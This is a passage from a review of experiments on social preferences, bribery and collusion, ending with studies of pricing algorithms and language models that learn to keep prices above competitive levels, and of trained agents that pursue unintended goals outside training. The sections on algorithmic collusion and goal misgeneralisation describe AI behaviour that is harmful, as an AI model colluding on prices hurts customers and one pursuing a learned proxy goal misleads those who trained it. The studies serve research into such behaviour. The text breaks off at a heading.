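*Homo moralis* has the best score but comes fourth on the BIC, so the ranking depends on how the researchers treat error and flexibility. Altruism does badly on every measure because it cannot produce reciprocity at these payoffs. An altruist cooperates with a cooperator only if she gives the other player's payoff a weight of at least 4/5, and at that weight she also cooperates with a defector.

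*Homo moralis* can reciprocate, but only if the moral weight, k, is very large. If both players plan to cooperate first and to return cooperation, each averages 30. If both plan to cooperate first but exploit a cooperator, each averages 27.5. Returning cooperation is therefore worth 2.5 more when both players follow the same plan. But if her partner actually cooperates, player A gains 20 by exploiting him when she moves second, which is half the time, so her average gain is 10. She returns cooperation only if 2.5k is at least 10(1 − k), which requires k to be at least 4/5.

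Conditional welfare and reciprocity are almost tied because they predict the same choices in this game. Cooperating with a cooperator leaves both players with 30, but cooperating with a defector leaves A 45 points behind. A player who cares about her partner only when he is not ahead of her will therefore choose as the reciprocity rule requires. Charness and Rabin's games separate the two by varying the partner's earlier conduct while keeping the final payoffs the same.

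### Estimating several motives together

A single dilemma gives too little information to estimate each person's mix of motives. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 games: six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. The actions had neutral names. Participants chose for both roles and stated their beliefs about every choice others would make. A random draw assigned the roles.

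The Prisoner's Dilemmas gave these results.

| R, S, T, P | Cooperated as first mover | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 10, 90, 15 | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| 55, 10, 90, 20 | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| 65, 20, 80, 25 | 35% | 29% | 13% |
| 65, 10, 90, 25 | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| 75, 20, 80, 30 | 43% | 50% | 4% |
| 75, 10, 90, 30 | 30% | 40% | 1% |

T + S is 100 in every game, which is always more than 2P, so a utilitarian always cooperates with a defector. She defects on a cooperator in the first game, where 2R is less than 100, and cooperates with one in the other five, where 2R is more than 100. If many participants were utilitarians, cooperation with cooperators would rise sharply between the first game and the second, but it rose by only five percentage points. In the first game, at most 10% of participants could have made both of the utilitarian's choices, because only 10%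 cooperated with a defector, which meant giving up 5 points to give the partner 75. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) have made the data public, so readers can count how many people made both choices.

In the ultimatum games, the first mover proposed either 50 each or a larger share for himself, and the second mover could accept the larger share or reject it, which left both with 10. When the proposal was 85 to 15, 19% rejected it, giving up 5 points to take 75 away from the proposer. More people did this than gave up 5 points to help a defector. No selfish player, utilitarian or universaliser would reject the proposal.

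### The comparison that identifies the Kantian part

In the trust games, the first mover can decline to invest, leaving both players with P. If she invests, the second mover can either give back, so that both get R, or keep, so that he gets T and she gets S. If P = 30, S = 10 and T = 90, and she is sure that he would keep, R does not affect the payoffs she expects from investing. Raising R from 50 to 70 should then not change her choice if she is selfish, utilitarian, averse to inequality or a reciprocator.

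R can matter to a partial universaliser who would give back herself. She imagines both players using her plan, in which case investing brings her R instead of 30. In actual play, she loses 20 by investing whenever she moves first, which is half the time. If she has no aversion to falling behind, she invests when k(R − 30) is at least 10(1 − k). So k must be at least 1/3 when R is 50, but only 1/5 when R is 70. Her choice depends on a payoff that she does not expect anyone to receive, which separates universalising from the other motives. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) show in an earlier draft that dictator games can't make this separation.

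The raw results cannot settle the matter, because beliefs moved too. Investment rose from 18% to 46% between these two games, but the average participant's estimate of how many others would give back also rose, from 19% to 31%. The researchers therefore used each person's stated beliefs to calculate the expected value of every plan, with the utility function

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × universalised payoff − g × (gap when behind) − b × (gap when ahead).

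The researchers allowed for mistakes with a logit model, in which people choose better plans more often but not always. The chance of choosing a plan with utility u is proportional to exp(u/λ), so a larger λ means more random choices. If one plan is worth 10 points more than another, a person with λ = 8.44 chooses it 3.3 times as often, and a person with λ = 3.96 chooses it 12.5 times as often. They looked for the values of k, g, b and λ that made the observed choices most likely, first for each person and then for a small number of types.

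| | Share | g (behind) | b (ahead) | k (Kantian) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| Two types: first | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 8.44 |
| Two types: second | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Three types: first | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 8.83 |
| Three types: second | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 6.47 |
| Three types: third | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 3.68 |

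These figures cover 112 people. The researchers excluded the other 24 because each had at least one implausibly large estimate. One standard criterion for choosing the number of types favours two types, while another favours three.

A full utilitarian would have g = −1/2 and b = 1/2, since she values a point equally whoever receives it. The lowest individual estimate of g among the 112 players was −0.19, so nobody came close. No one was a full universaliser either, as the highest k was 0.72.

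Every type has a positive k, but it has little effect on behaviour. If someone of the larger of the two types expects others to keep and plans to give back whether or not she invests, raising R from 50 to 70 increases her chance of investing only from 20% to 24%. People of the smaller type have the same k, yet they defected throughout in 84% of their Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Results for individuals are also less uniform than the types suggest. Van Leeuwen and Alger used the BIC to compare versions of the model for each person. The best version included k for 21 of the 112 people and b for 77, and was plain selfishness for another 21. Van Leeuwen and Alger point out that 18 observations per person may be too few to reject selfishness. By the same reasoning, 18 may be too few to detect a small k.

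### How well the estimates predict

Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to past choices, so van Leeuwen and Alger also tested how well their models predicted choices that hadn't been used to fit them. They estimated each person's motives from 17 of the 18 games, predicted that person's complete plan for the remaining game, and repeated this with each game left out in turn.

| Motives in the model | Plans predicted correctly |
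|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 20.8% |
| Selfishness only | 48.8% |
| Selfishness and inequality | 55.2% |
| Selfishness, inequality and Kantian concern | 55.5% |
| Selfishness, inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Adding a concern for inequality to a selfish model clearly improves predictions, and so does adding reciprocity. Adding the Kantian concern on its own improves them by 0.3 points, but adding it to a model that already includes reciprocity makes them slightly worse. These results provide only weak evidence for a motive that appears in the estimates for every type.

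The case for including k is stronger if people dislike risk. When the researchers assumed logarithmic utility, in which each extra point is worth less than the one before, k roughly doubled to 0.20 for the population as a whole and the model fitted better. The versions with k then predicted substantially better than those without it when there were only one or two types of people. But the same assumption made b, the concern for a partner who has less, negative for about 40% of people, who appeared to enjoy being ahead. The sign of k is therefore more robust than the sign of b.

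The reciprocity estimates are harder to interpret. If players are assumed to be risk-neutral, the smaller of the two types appears to mind being ahead less after the partner has behaved well, which is the opposite of ordinary reciprocity. Van Leeuwen and Alger call this counterintuitive and find less of it when they allow for risk aversion. Including reciprocity improves the predictions, but the model may misrepresent how reciprocity works.

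### Asking for a choice in every contingency

In all three studies, second movers stated their responses before learning what the first mover had done, which researchers call the strategy method. If experimenters waited for real first moves, they would see only half of each response pattern, and few responses to moves that people seldom make. For example, when Charness and Rabin's first movers could take 550 each, only 4% in Barcelona passed the choice to the other player.

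Critics object that people may respond differently to an imagined defection than to a real one. A player who can plan calmly while filling in a form may be angry after actually losing money. Charness and Rabin cite two studies in which asking about imagined moves made little difference and two in which it somewhat changed cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They doubt that it mattered much in their own games. An experimenter can check by having a second group respond to actual moves at the same payoffs.

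Asking people to choose for both roles may be a larger problem. Van Leeuwen and Alger could not avoid this, because a universaliser needs a plan for each role before the draw. They cite an experiment by Iriberri and Rey-Biel in which uncertainty about roles made people less selfish and more inclined to maximise the total payoff in dictator games, and they accept that their own estimates of social preferences may therefore be upper bounds. The same concern seems to apply to the Kantian estimate, since someone who has just decided what to do in each role may naturally ask what would happen if everyone decided as she did.

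Asking players what they expect others to do can also change how they play. In public goods games, according to van Leeuwen and Alger, one study found that asking for beliefs lowered contributions, another that it raised them, and a third that it had no effect. Paying for accurate predictions gives players a reason to answer carefully, but it also lets those who cooperate insure themselves against losses by predicting defection. Van Leeuwen and Alger reduced this risk by paying for choices in one randomly drawn game and for beliefs in another.

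### Neutral and moral labels

Neutral labels prevent people from cooperating merely because the experimenter has called an action cooperative. But they may also hide the norm that a rule follower would apply, so experiments that use them can underestimate how many people follow rules.

In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) varied the labels on the options in a trade-off game, where a player chooses between an equal division and one with a larger total. Relabelling an option as the moral choice shifted behaviour although the payoffs stayed the same. Selfishness, joint welfare and inequality aversion all rank the options by their payoffs, so none of them explains the shift. Capraro and Rand conclude that people are generous because they prefer to act morally, not because they value equality or efficiency in themselves.

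This conclusion may be too strong. A person who cares about both equality and the total may be nearly indifferent between the two divisions, so a weak desire for the experimenter's approval could decide her choice. Measuring how large a payoff difference a label can overcome would be more informative. If people followed the label even when doing so greatly reduced the pair's total payoff, a weak desire for approval would be a much less plausible explanation.

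### Efficiency or a norm

In all three experiments with measured payoffs, few people behaved like full utilitarians or always cooperated. Many gave up something to help a partner, but they did so less often if the partner had acted selfishly or if helping would leave them with less than the partner. The results differ on how much people mind being behind. Van Leeuwen and Alger find that most types dislike it, while about half of Charness and Rabin's choosers gave up 25 to put the other player far ahead. This may be because a person in the trust games and Prisoner's Dilemmas usually falls behind because her partner has exploited her, whereas in the dictator games the other player has done nothing.

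It is less clear why people help at all. On an efficiency-based reading, they value a larger total payoff but care less about partners who are ahead or have behaved badly. On a norm-based reading, they follow a rule such as returning cooperation, and the total rises as a side effect. The Kantian estimate does not distinguish these readings, because universalisers and rule utilitarians rank plans the same way when roles are random. A positive k is evidence that people consider what would happen if everyone chose as they do, but it does not show whether they care about the rule itself or about the total that would result if everyone followed it.

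A moral label could help to distinguish concern for the total payoff from norm-following in van Leeuwen and Alger's first Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting on a cooperator raises the total from 90 to 100. An experiment could show half of the participants neutral names for the choices and describe cooperation to the other half as the right thing to do. Someone who cares only about the total would defect on a cooperator under either description, while someone who follows the norm would have a reason to cooperate once she recognised that the norm applied.

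## Experiments on harm to third parties, with people and pricing algorithms

To find out whether people take outsiders' losses into account, an experimenter has to run the same game with and without victims, or at least with more and less harm. Without this comparison, a study with victims can show that people are willing to harm outsiders, but not whether the harm made them less willing to cooperate. Among the experiments that make the comparison, harm to outsiders reduced cooperation in some, made no visible difference in one, and eventually increased it in another.

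### Bribery when the other pairs are the victims

In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) had students in Bonn play 30 rounds with the same partner. In each round, a firm could pay a fee of 2 points to offer an official up to 9 points. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered. She then chose between option X, worth 36 to each of them, and option Y, worth 56 to the firm and 30 to her. The instructions called the players only "player 1" and "player 2" and didn't mention bribes.

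In the control treatment, Y affected nobody outside the pair. In a second treatment, it also took 3 points from each of the 16 other participants in the session. Y raises the pair's total by 14 points but takes 48 from the others in total, so an official who maximises everyone's welfare chooses Y in the control and X when there are victims, while one who maximises only the pair's welfare chooses Y in both. If both players were selfish and understood the game, there would be no bribes, because they know which round is the last.

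| | No victims | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 4.58 | 4.52 |
| Rounds in which the official chose Y | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The harm appears to have made no difference. An official who values the firm's points as much as her own should stop choosing Y if she gives each outsider's points a weight above 14/48, or about 0.29. Few officials seem to have cared that much. But each treatment had only 18 pairs, and officials ranged from never choosing Y to always choosing it, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a substantial minority of officials avoided Y because of the harm.

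The same number of pairs was enough to detect an effect of punishment. In a third treatment, which also had victims, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and be excluded from further play. Officials in this treatment chose Y in only about 43% of rounds, so this small risk influenced the players more than the certain loss to others did.

Barr and Serra (2008), in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery in a petty corruption experiment*, suggest another reason why the victims made no difference. Every victim could also harm others, and a participant who expects the other pairs to take her points may see no reason to protect theirs. If so, the experiment shows how people treat rivals they expect to harm them, which may differ from how they treat bystanders.

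### Bribery when the victims are bystanders

Barr and Serra removed this complication by giving the victims no decisions to make. Their 195 participants, all Oxford students, played once, in sessions of five citizens, five officials and five bystanders. A citizen could pay 1 point to offer an official a bribe of 1 to 20 points. If the official accepted, the citizen received a service worth 16 points and the official paid a cost of 5. The service followed automatically, so neither had to trust the other. Officials stated in advance which bribes they would accept.

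An accepted bribe raised the pair's total by 16 − 1 − 5 = 10 points, whatever the bribe's size. It also took either 1 or 4 points from each of the five bystanders, for a total harm of 5 or 20. A full-welfare maximiser would therefore take part in bribery at the lower level of harm and refuse at the higher one. The experiment had no control without victims, but comparing the two levels identifies this objective just as well. The comparison is less useful for identifying followers of the no-harm rule, who would refuse at both levels, because some people might refuse to bribe even when nobody is hurt.

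Six of the 13 sessions used neutral wording, and the other seven used words such as "bribe" and "public official".

| | Total harm of 5 | Total harm of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who offered no bribe, neutral wording | 7% | 13% |
| Citizens who offered no bribe, corruption wording | 20% | 55% |
| Officials who refused every bribe, neutral wording | 0% | 20% |
| Officials who refused every bribe, corruption wording | 13% | 35% |

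With both wordings combined, the share of citizens who offered nothing rose from 13% to 37% as the harm increased, and the share of officials who refused everything rose from 7% to 29%. Both increases are statistically significant at the 5% level. The separate rows are less reliable because each percentage comes from only 15 or 20 people. In the first row, for example, the increase is from one citizen to two.

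Most citizens still offered a bribe when it would do more harm than good, so most were neither full-welfare maximisers nor followers of a no-harm rule. At most 13% of those in the low-harm sessions could have been following that rule. The citizens who changed their behaviour were not necessarily full-welfare maximisers. The most common bribe was 10, which gives the citizen and the official 5 each. Suppose a citizen cares nothing for the official and expects him to accept. At the higher level of harm, she would not offer that bribe if she gives each bystander's points more than 1/4 of the weight she gives her own. At the lower level, she would refuse only if she gives them more weight than her own.

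At the higher level of harm, 13% of citizens offered nothing under neutral wording, compared with 55% under corruption wording. Payoffs alone can't explain this difference, which suggests, as with Capraro and Rand's moral labels, that some people were following a norm. The wording had no significant effect on officials. Barr and Serra think that students can easily see themselves as citizens but may only have been playing a role as officials.

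Passive victims may not explain why Barr and Serra's result differs from Abbink and colleagues'. Barr and Serra cite an experiment by Cameron, Chaudhuri and colleagues in which the victims were also passive, yet increasing the harm to them had no effect on bribery. Barr and Serra's game also differs in that the official can't take the money and then refuse the favour. In Abbink and colleagues' game, an official who had accepted 6 points may have felt she owed the firm something, and this may have outweighed any concern for the other pairs.

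### Prisoner's Dilemmas with an outsider

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2012), in *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two insiders can harm an outsider by cooperating, as colluding firms harm their customers. They found that the harm significantly reduced conditional cooperation, which is cooperation that depends on the partner also cooperating. They conclude that only guilt aversion can explain the reduction, and not inequality aversion, reciprocity or a concern for the total payoff. A guilt-averse person dislikes letting others down, so her choice depends on what she thinks they expect of her. The guilt was strongest when the insiders gained at the outsider's expense.

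If this is right, the people who stopped cooperating were not maximising full welfare, although a full-welfare maximiser would also stop if the harm were large enough. An experimenter could separate the two motives by telling A what the outsider expects. A guilt-averse player should cooperate more readily if the outsider already expects to be harmed, whereas the outsider's expectations don't matter to a full-welfare maximiser or a follower of the no-harm rule.

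*Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) also links the effect to guilt. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation could harm a passive third party. This particularly affected guilt-averse women, who cooperated less often whether or not they knew their partner's personal characteristics. Men and women cooperated equally often when no third party could be harmed. Without this comparison, an observer might have concluded that these women were less cooperative in general.

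Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, found the opposite effect in a repeated game. They had 120 students at the University of Stavanger play a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 40, S = 12, T = 50 and P = 25. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Players changed partners when a match ended, and every session had at least 31 matches. Half of the students played with no outsiders. For the other half, each defection also produced a donation of 25 to a student organisation that provides services on campus.

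Cooperating therefore cost the organisation 25. By the limits derived earlier for collusion games, a full-welfare maximiser stops cooperating with a cooperator when the harm exceeds 2R − T − S = 18, and with a defector when it exceeds T + S − 2P = 12. Since 25 exceeds both limits, she would always defect in the donation game. A selfish player has reason to cooperate in either version if her partner plays GRIM, because the chance of another round is 75% and only 40% is required.

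| Share of choices that were cooperative | No outsiders | Cooperation prevents a donation |
|---|---|---|
| First match, first round | 55% | 35% |
| First match, all rounds | 44% | 23% |
| All matches, first round | 49% | 57% |
| All matches, all rounds | 37% | 48% |

The students at first cooperated less when cooperating prevented a donation, but from about the tenth match on they cooperated more. The overall difference of 11 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. When Johnsen and Kvaløy adjust for personal characteristics and for the match and round, the difference rises to 14 points and is significant at the 1% level.

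Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the reversal with a theory by Malmendier and Schmidt, in which people care more about a partner who treats them better than they expected. Players who think that others value the donations don't expect cooperation, so they become more attached to a partner who cooperates. Real cartels may form similar bonds. Johnsen and Kvaløy mention the lysine cartel, in which the five largest producers of the animal feed additive doubled its world price. Investigators recorded a member saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

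The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. Each version had only three sessions of 20 students. Because players changed partners within a session, a few persistent cooperators could have influenced everyone else in it. Johnsen and Kvaløy's standard errors account for repeated choices by the same person but not for this kind of influence, so they are probably too small. The later increase could also have come from selfish players who felt no loyalty to their partners but learned that they would earn more in the long run by cooperating.

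The first choice of the first match avoids these problems, because nobody has yet influenced anyone. The 20-point drop in cooperation there suggests that some students cared about the organisation. But a selfish student who thought that others cared might also have defected, because they expected more defection from others. Asking the students what they expected their partners to do would have helped separate these explanations.

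### Lying together

In some collusion experiments, the only third party is the experimenter. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of participants in Germany roll dice in private. Player A rolled and reported a number. Player B saw that report, then rolled and reported a number. If the reports matched, each player received that number in euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Each pair did this 20 times. Honest players would report a match one time in six on average.

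| | Share of matching reports |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 17% |
| Pairs in which both gain from a match | 82% |
| Pairs in which B gets €1 whatever she reports | 42% |
| One person rolling and reporting twice | 55% |

Seven treatments used 20 pairs each, or 280 people, and another 36 people played alone. The third row is the most informative about motives, because B gains nothing there by lying. These pairs still reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have, so some B players must have been willing to lie for their partners' benefit.

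The difference between pairs and individuals is harder to interpret. Someone who lies with a partner may want to benefit the partner, or may find lying more acceptable because the partner lies too. When both players gained from a match, all five B players whose partners reported a six every time also reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15. Since B sees A's reports, this fits either explanation.

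The money came from the experimental budget in every treatment, so the study can't show whether the players gave any weight to the loser. A player who wanted to maximise everyone's total payoff, including the experimenter's, would be indifferent between a true and a false report. The study does test whether players follow a rule of honesty when lying would benefit them and their partners.

*Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), combines 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 tasks. It finds more dishonesty when third parties are not harmed. This agrees with Barr and Serra's result, and the sample is far larger. However, tasks with victims may differ from tasks without them in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than one between two versions of the same game.

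### Algorithms that learn to set prices

The programmer chooses a pricing algorithm's objective. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. For each recent combination of prices, an algorithm estimates how much profit every price it could set next will eventually bring, and it updates these estimates as profits come in. It starts with no information about the market and can't communicate with its rival.

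In their main example, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells to a share of customers equal to

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive benchmark, about 1.473, is the price at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price for one period. The collusive benchmark, about 1.925, is the price that maximises the firms' joint profit. If each firm can choose only between these two prices, the formula gives these results per 100 customers.

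| | Each firm's profit | Pair total | Consumer surplus | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.925 | 33.7, 33.7 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| One charges 1.925, the other 1.473 | 11.8, 36.8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| Both charge 1.473 | 22.3, 22.3 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |

The market is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for the firms, and a full-welfare maximiser would charge the lower price whatever the other firm did, as in the duopoly analysed earlier.

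The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Their profits rose above the competitive level by roughly 70% to 90% of the gap between the competitive and collusive levels. At 80%, each firm would earn about 31.5 in the table's units. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

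This punishment shows that the algorithms had not simply failed to learn how to compete. It is not evidence of loyalty to the other firm, because each algorithm's reward was its own profit, with future profits discounted by only 5% per period. A selfish player that patient has good reason to collude with a rival who punishes price cuts. The result is also not meaningful evidence of indifference to customers, because consumer surplus was never part of the reward or the information the algorithms received.

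### Language models as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same kind of market. In each period, a model received the recent prices, sales and profits and its own earlier notes, then chose a price and wrote new notes. Most of the experiments used GPT-4, now an old model, so the price levels may not carry over to current systems.

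Both main prompts told the model to maximise its user's long-run profit. The first added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the second that charging less than a competitor usually sells more of the product. Pairs of models reached prices above the competitive level under both prompts, with higher prices under the first. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the models' written plans, where passages about avoiding a price war led to higher prices.

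The two prompts set the same objective, but a remark about sales was enough to change how the models pursued it and what prices they set. Someone who saw only the prices might have concluded that one pair of models gave more weight to each other's profits, or less to customers, but the prompts support neither conclusion.

Neither prompt asked the model to consider customers or the rival firm's profit. To find out whether a model gives weight to either, an experimenter could leave the objective unspecified and announce the last period when it arrives. In that period, a selfish model should cut its price, while a model that maximises the two firms' combined profit should keep its price high. A model that maximises total welfare, including customers', should charge less than the collusive price in every period. The experimenter would also have to say whether the customers are real. A model that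 recognises a simulation has no customers to protect, so it may charge a high price even if it would count customers' losses in a real market.

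## Agents trained on a known objective and tested on other games

Researchers can use trained agents to check whether a diagnostic game works, because they choose the objective each agent is trained on. With people, they can only compare one test's results with another's, because they never learn for certain what a participant wanted. If they train an agent to maximise joint welfare, they know the intended answer in advance, so if a game classifies that agent as a rule follower, something has gone wrong.

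The problem may lie in the agent rather than the game, however, because the agent may have learned something other than its stated objective. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded choices, so knowing the reward does not prove what goal the agent learned. In the 3, 0, 4, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can earn the highest joint-welfare reward by adding up the payoffs, by always cooperating, or by always picking the action with a particular label. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 environments unlike those the agents had trained in. They note that such agents often pursue unintended goals outside training.

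If a researcher trains several agents in the same way on different objectives, and a new game classifies each of them correctly, the training and the game have probably both worked. A misclassification is ambiguous because either the training or the game could have failed.

### Moral rewards in three repeated games

Tennant and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with simple agents that used Q-learning, the method behind the pricing algorithms. Two agents played the same game for 10,000 rounds. In each round, both agents observed both players' last moves, chose an action and received a reward. They chose at random at first and gradually switched to the actions that had earned the most.

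A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff, and a utilitarian agent's was the pair's total. The rule-based agents lost 5 for defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the last round, or gained 5 whenever they cooperated. Another agent was rewarded for equality, with a reward of

1 − (gap between the payoffs)/(sum of the payoffs).

A sixth agent received an equal mixture of the equality reward and a rescaled reward for cooperating. The three games had these payoffs.

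| Game | R, S, T, P | Total with 0, 1, 2 cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (a two-player Chicken) | 4, 2, 5, 1 | 2, 7, 8 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 10 |

The selfish agent's best replies differ from game to game. The utilitarian agent earns most by cooperating in every round of every game, because each additional cooperator raises the total payoff. The agent rewarded for cooperation and the mixed agent also always earn most by cooperating. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the mixed agent gets 0.7 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting.

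The equality agent is easier to distinguish. It gets 1 whenever both players make the same choice, so it has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and it defects against a known defector. But in these games the utilitarian agent never has an immediate reason to act differently from the unconditional cooperator, whoever its partner is and however many rounds they play. Separating those two would have required a game in which cooperating sometimes lowers the total payoff, such as Deadlock.

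These agents also can't show whether an objective carries over to a new game. Each one learns eight numbers, an estimated value for each of two actions after each of four pairs of last moves, and never sees the payoff matrix. If a researcher moved it to another game without further training, it would repeat its old choices whatever the new payoffs were. A language model can read the payoffs of a game it has never played, so its choices there could in principle follow from its objective.

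### A language model trained on one Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated 3, 0, 4, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded answers more likely while limiting how far the model changes at each step. One version's reward was its own payoff, another's was the pair's total payoff, and a third's was a 3-point penalty for defecting on a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. They repeated the training with five random seeds to check that the results did not depend on a single run.

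The penalty of 3 is large enough to change the choices of an agent that also cares about its own payoff. Suppose an agent received its payoff minus the penalty. After the partner had cooperated, the agent would get 3 or 0 by cooperating and 1 or −2 by defecting, depending on the partner's current move, so cooperating would be better in both cases. After the partner had defected, there would be no penalty, so defecting would be better in both cases. The agent would therefore play tit-for-tat, except perhaps in the first round. The penalty alone would not restrict what the agent does after the partner has defected.

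The researchers found that a model first trained to be selfish could unlearn its strategy when they trained it on a moral reward. They then tested whether the strategies carried over to four other games, with an opponent that chose at random:

- Chicken, with R = 2, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0.
- Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0 and T = 3, and with P between S and T, as in any Stag Hunt.
- Bach or Stravinsky, another name for the battle of the sexes. If the players choose the same action, one gets 3 and the other 2, and which player gets more depends on the action. If they choose differently, both get 0.
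- Defective Coordination, in which both players get 1 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect, and 0 if they choose differently.

They scored the models by moral regret, the best attainable score on a moral reward minus the score the model obtained. If a model never defects on a partner who has just cooperated, its regret on the rule-based reward is zero. A model that chose at random against a random partner would break the rule in a quarter of rounds and lose an average of 0.75 points per round.

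Tennant and colleagues conclude that some of the moral strategies carried over to several of the other games. The utilitarian-trained model is the most useful test of this, because a utilitarian's choice should change with the payoffs. But the model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, and its regret was highest in Defective Coordination, the one game where defection maximized joint welfare.

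### What a fixed habit of cooperating would score

Tennant and colleagues do not calculate how well a pair would do if the model ignored the payoffs and always cooperated, but the payoffs are enough to work it out. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the pair's total in the training game is 6 in half the rounds and 4 in the other half, an average of 5, or 0.83 of the largest possible total. The table gives this share for each game, along with the largest share that any strategy could expect against the same opponent.

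| Game | Total when A cooperates with a cooperator, with a defector | Largest total in the game | Share from always cooperating | Best expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | 6, 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chicken | 4, 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stag Hunt | 8, 3 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5, 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Defective Coordination | 2, 0 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

The order of these shares fits the regrets that Tennant and colleagues report for the utilitarian-trained model, so those regrets may reflect only a fixed tendency to cooperate. The match can only be approximate, because the researchers normalise regret for the games' different maximum totals without giving the formula, and a different formula could change the sizes of the gaps.

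The last column shows why four of the five games reveal so little. Against a random opponent, a perfect utilitarian would also always cooperate in the training game, Chicken and Stag Hunt, and would have no preference in Bach or Stravinsky. If regret is measured from the largest total in the matrix, even she would have a regret of 0.31 in Stag Hunt and 0.10 in Chicken, entirely because the opponent moves at random.

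Only Defective Coordination distinguishes the habit from the objective. A utilitarian facing a random opponent defects, because the expected total is 4 instead of 1. But a selfish player defects too, because her own expected payoff is 2 instead of 0.5. The two players' payoffs are always equal, so both types switch to cooperation at the same point, when the other player is more than 80% likely to cooperate. A model that always defects would do perfectly on joint welfare in this game, and so would look more utilitarian than the model trained on the utilitarian objective.

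The result is still good evidence against the simplest claim, that training on total payoffs in one Prisoner's Dilemma gives a model a utilitarian objective it can apply elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model learned an unconditional rule, because a model this small may have learned to give some weight to the total but be unable to work out which action raises it against an unpredictable opponent. Asking the model for the expected total of each action would help to distinguish a lack of ability from a different objective.

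The rule-based reward is even easier to satisfy by always taking the same action. A model that always cooperates never defects against a cooperator, so its regret on that reward is zero in all five games. Its cooperation with defectors would not show that it had learned the unconditional rule to cooperate, because the rule against defecting on cooperators also permits cooperating with defectors.

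Better tests would stay close to the training game but change the right answer. One test could replace the payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 with those of Deadlock, 2, 0, 5, 4, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Against a random opponent, cooperating then gives an expected total payoff of 4.5 and defecting gives 6.5, so a utilitarian should switch to defecting and an unconditional cooperator should not. The researchers could also keep their Chicken game but use an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time. A utilitarian should defect when that probability is above 5/6, and here defecting gives an expected total of 4.5, against 4.1 from cooperating.

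*MoralReason* (2025) criticises the study on related grounds, arguing that the training and test games are so similar, and the training so long, that it is hard to prove the model generalised. The objection is fair, but answering it requires test games where the correct choice differs from the one in training. Changing only the story would not be enough. A game about two farmers with the same payoffs as the training game would look very different, but a model that always cooperates would still pass.

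### Instructions and action labels

In their experiments, Tennant and colleagues prompt the model to choose so as to get the highest score. A model trained on joint welfare therefore has one objective from its training and another from the prompt. If it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its training has apparently overridden the instruction, which makes the effect of the training more impressive. Defection is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the moral objective, or may have learned it and followed the instruction anyway. Researchers could distinguish these cases by repeating each game with a prompt that describes the payoffs and requests a choice, without an instruction to maximize the score.

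The action labels cause a separate problem. During training, one token always stood for cooperating and another for defecting, and the model's behaviour changed when the researchers swapped their meanings. A player who had learned only an objective would be unaffected by the swap, because the prompt gives the payoff of each action. Some of what the model learned must therefore have been tied to the tokens themselves. That does not amount to learning a rule, since even someone who follows the unconditional rule has to recognise which action counts as cooperating.

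### Training on selfish and universalising utilities

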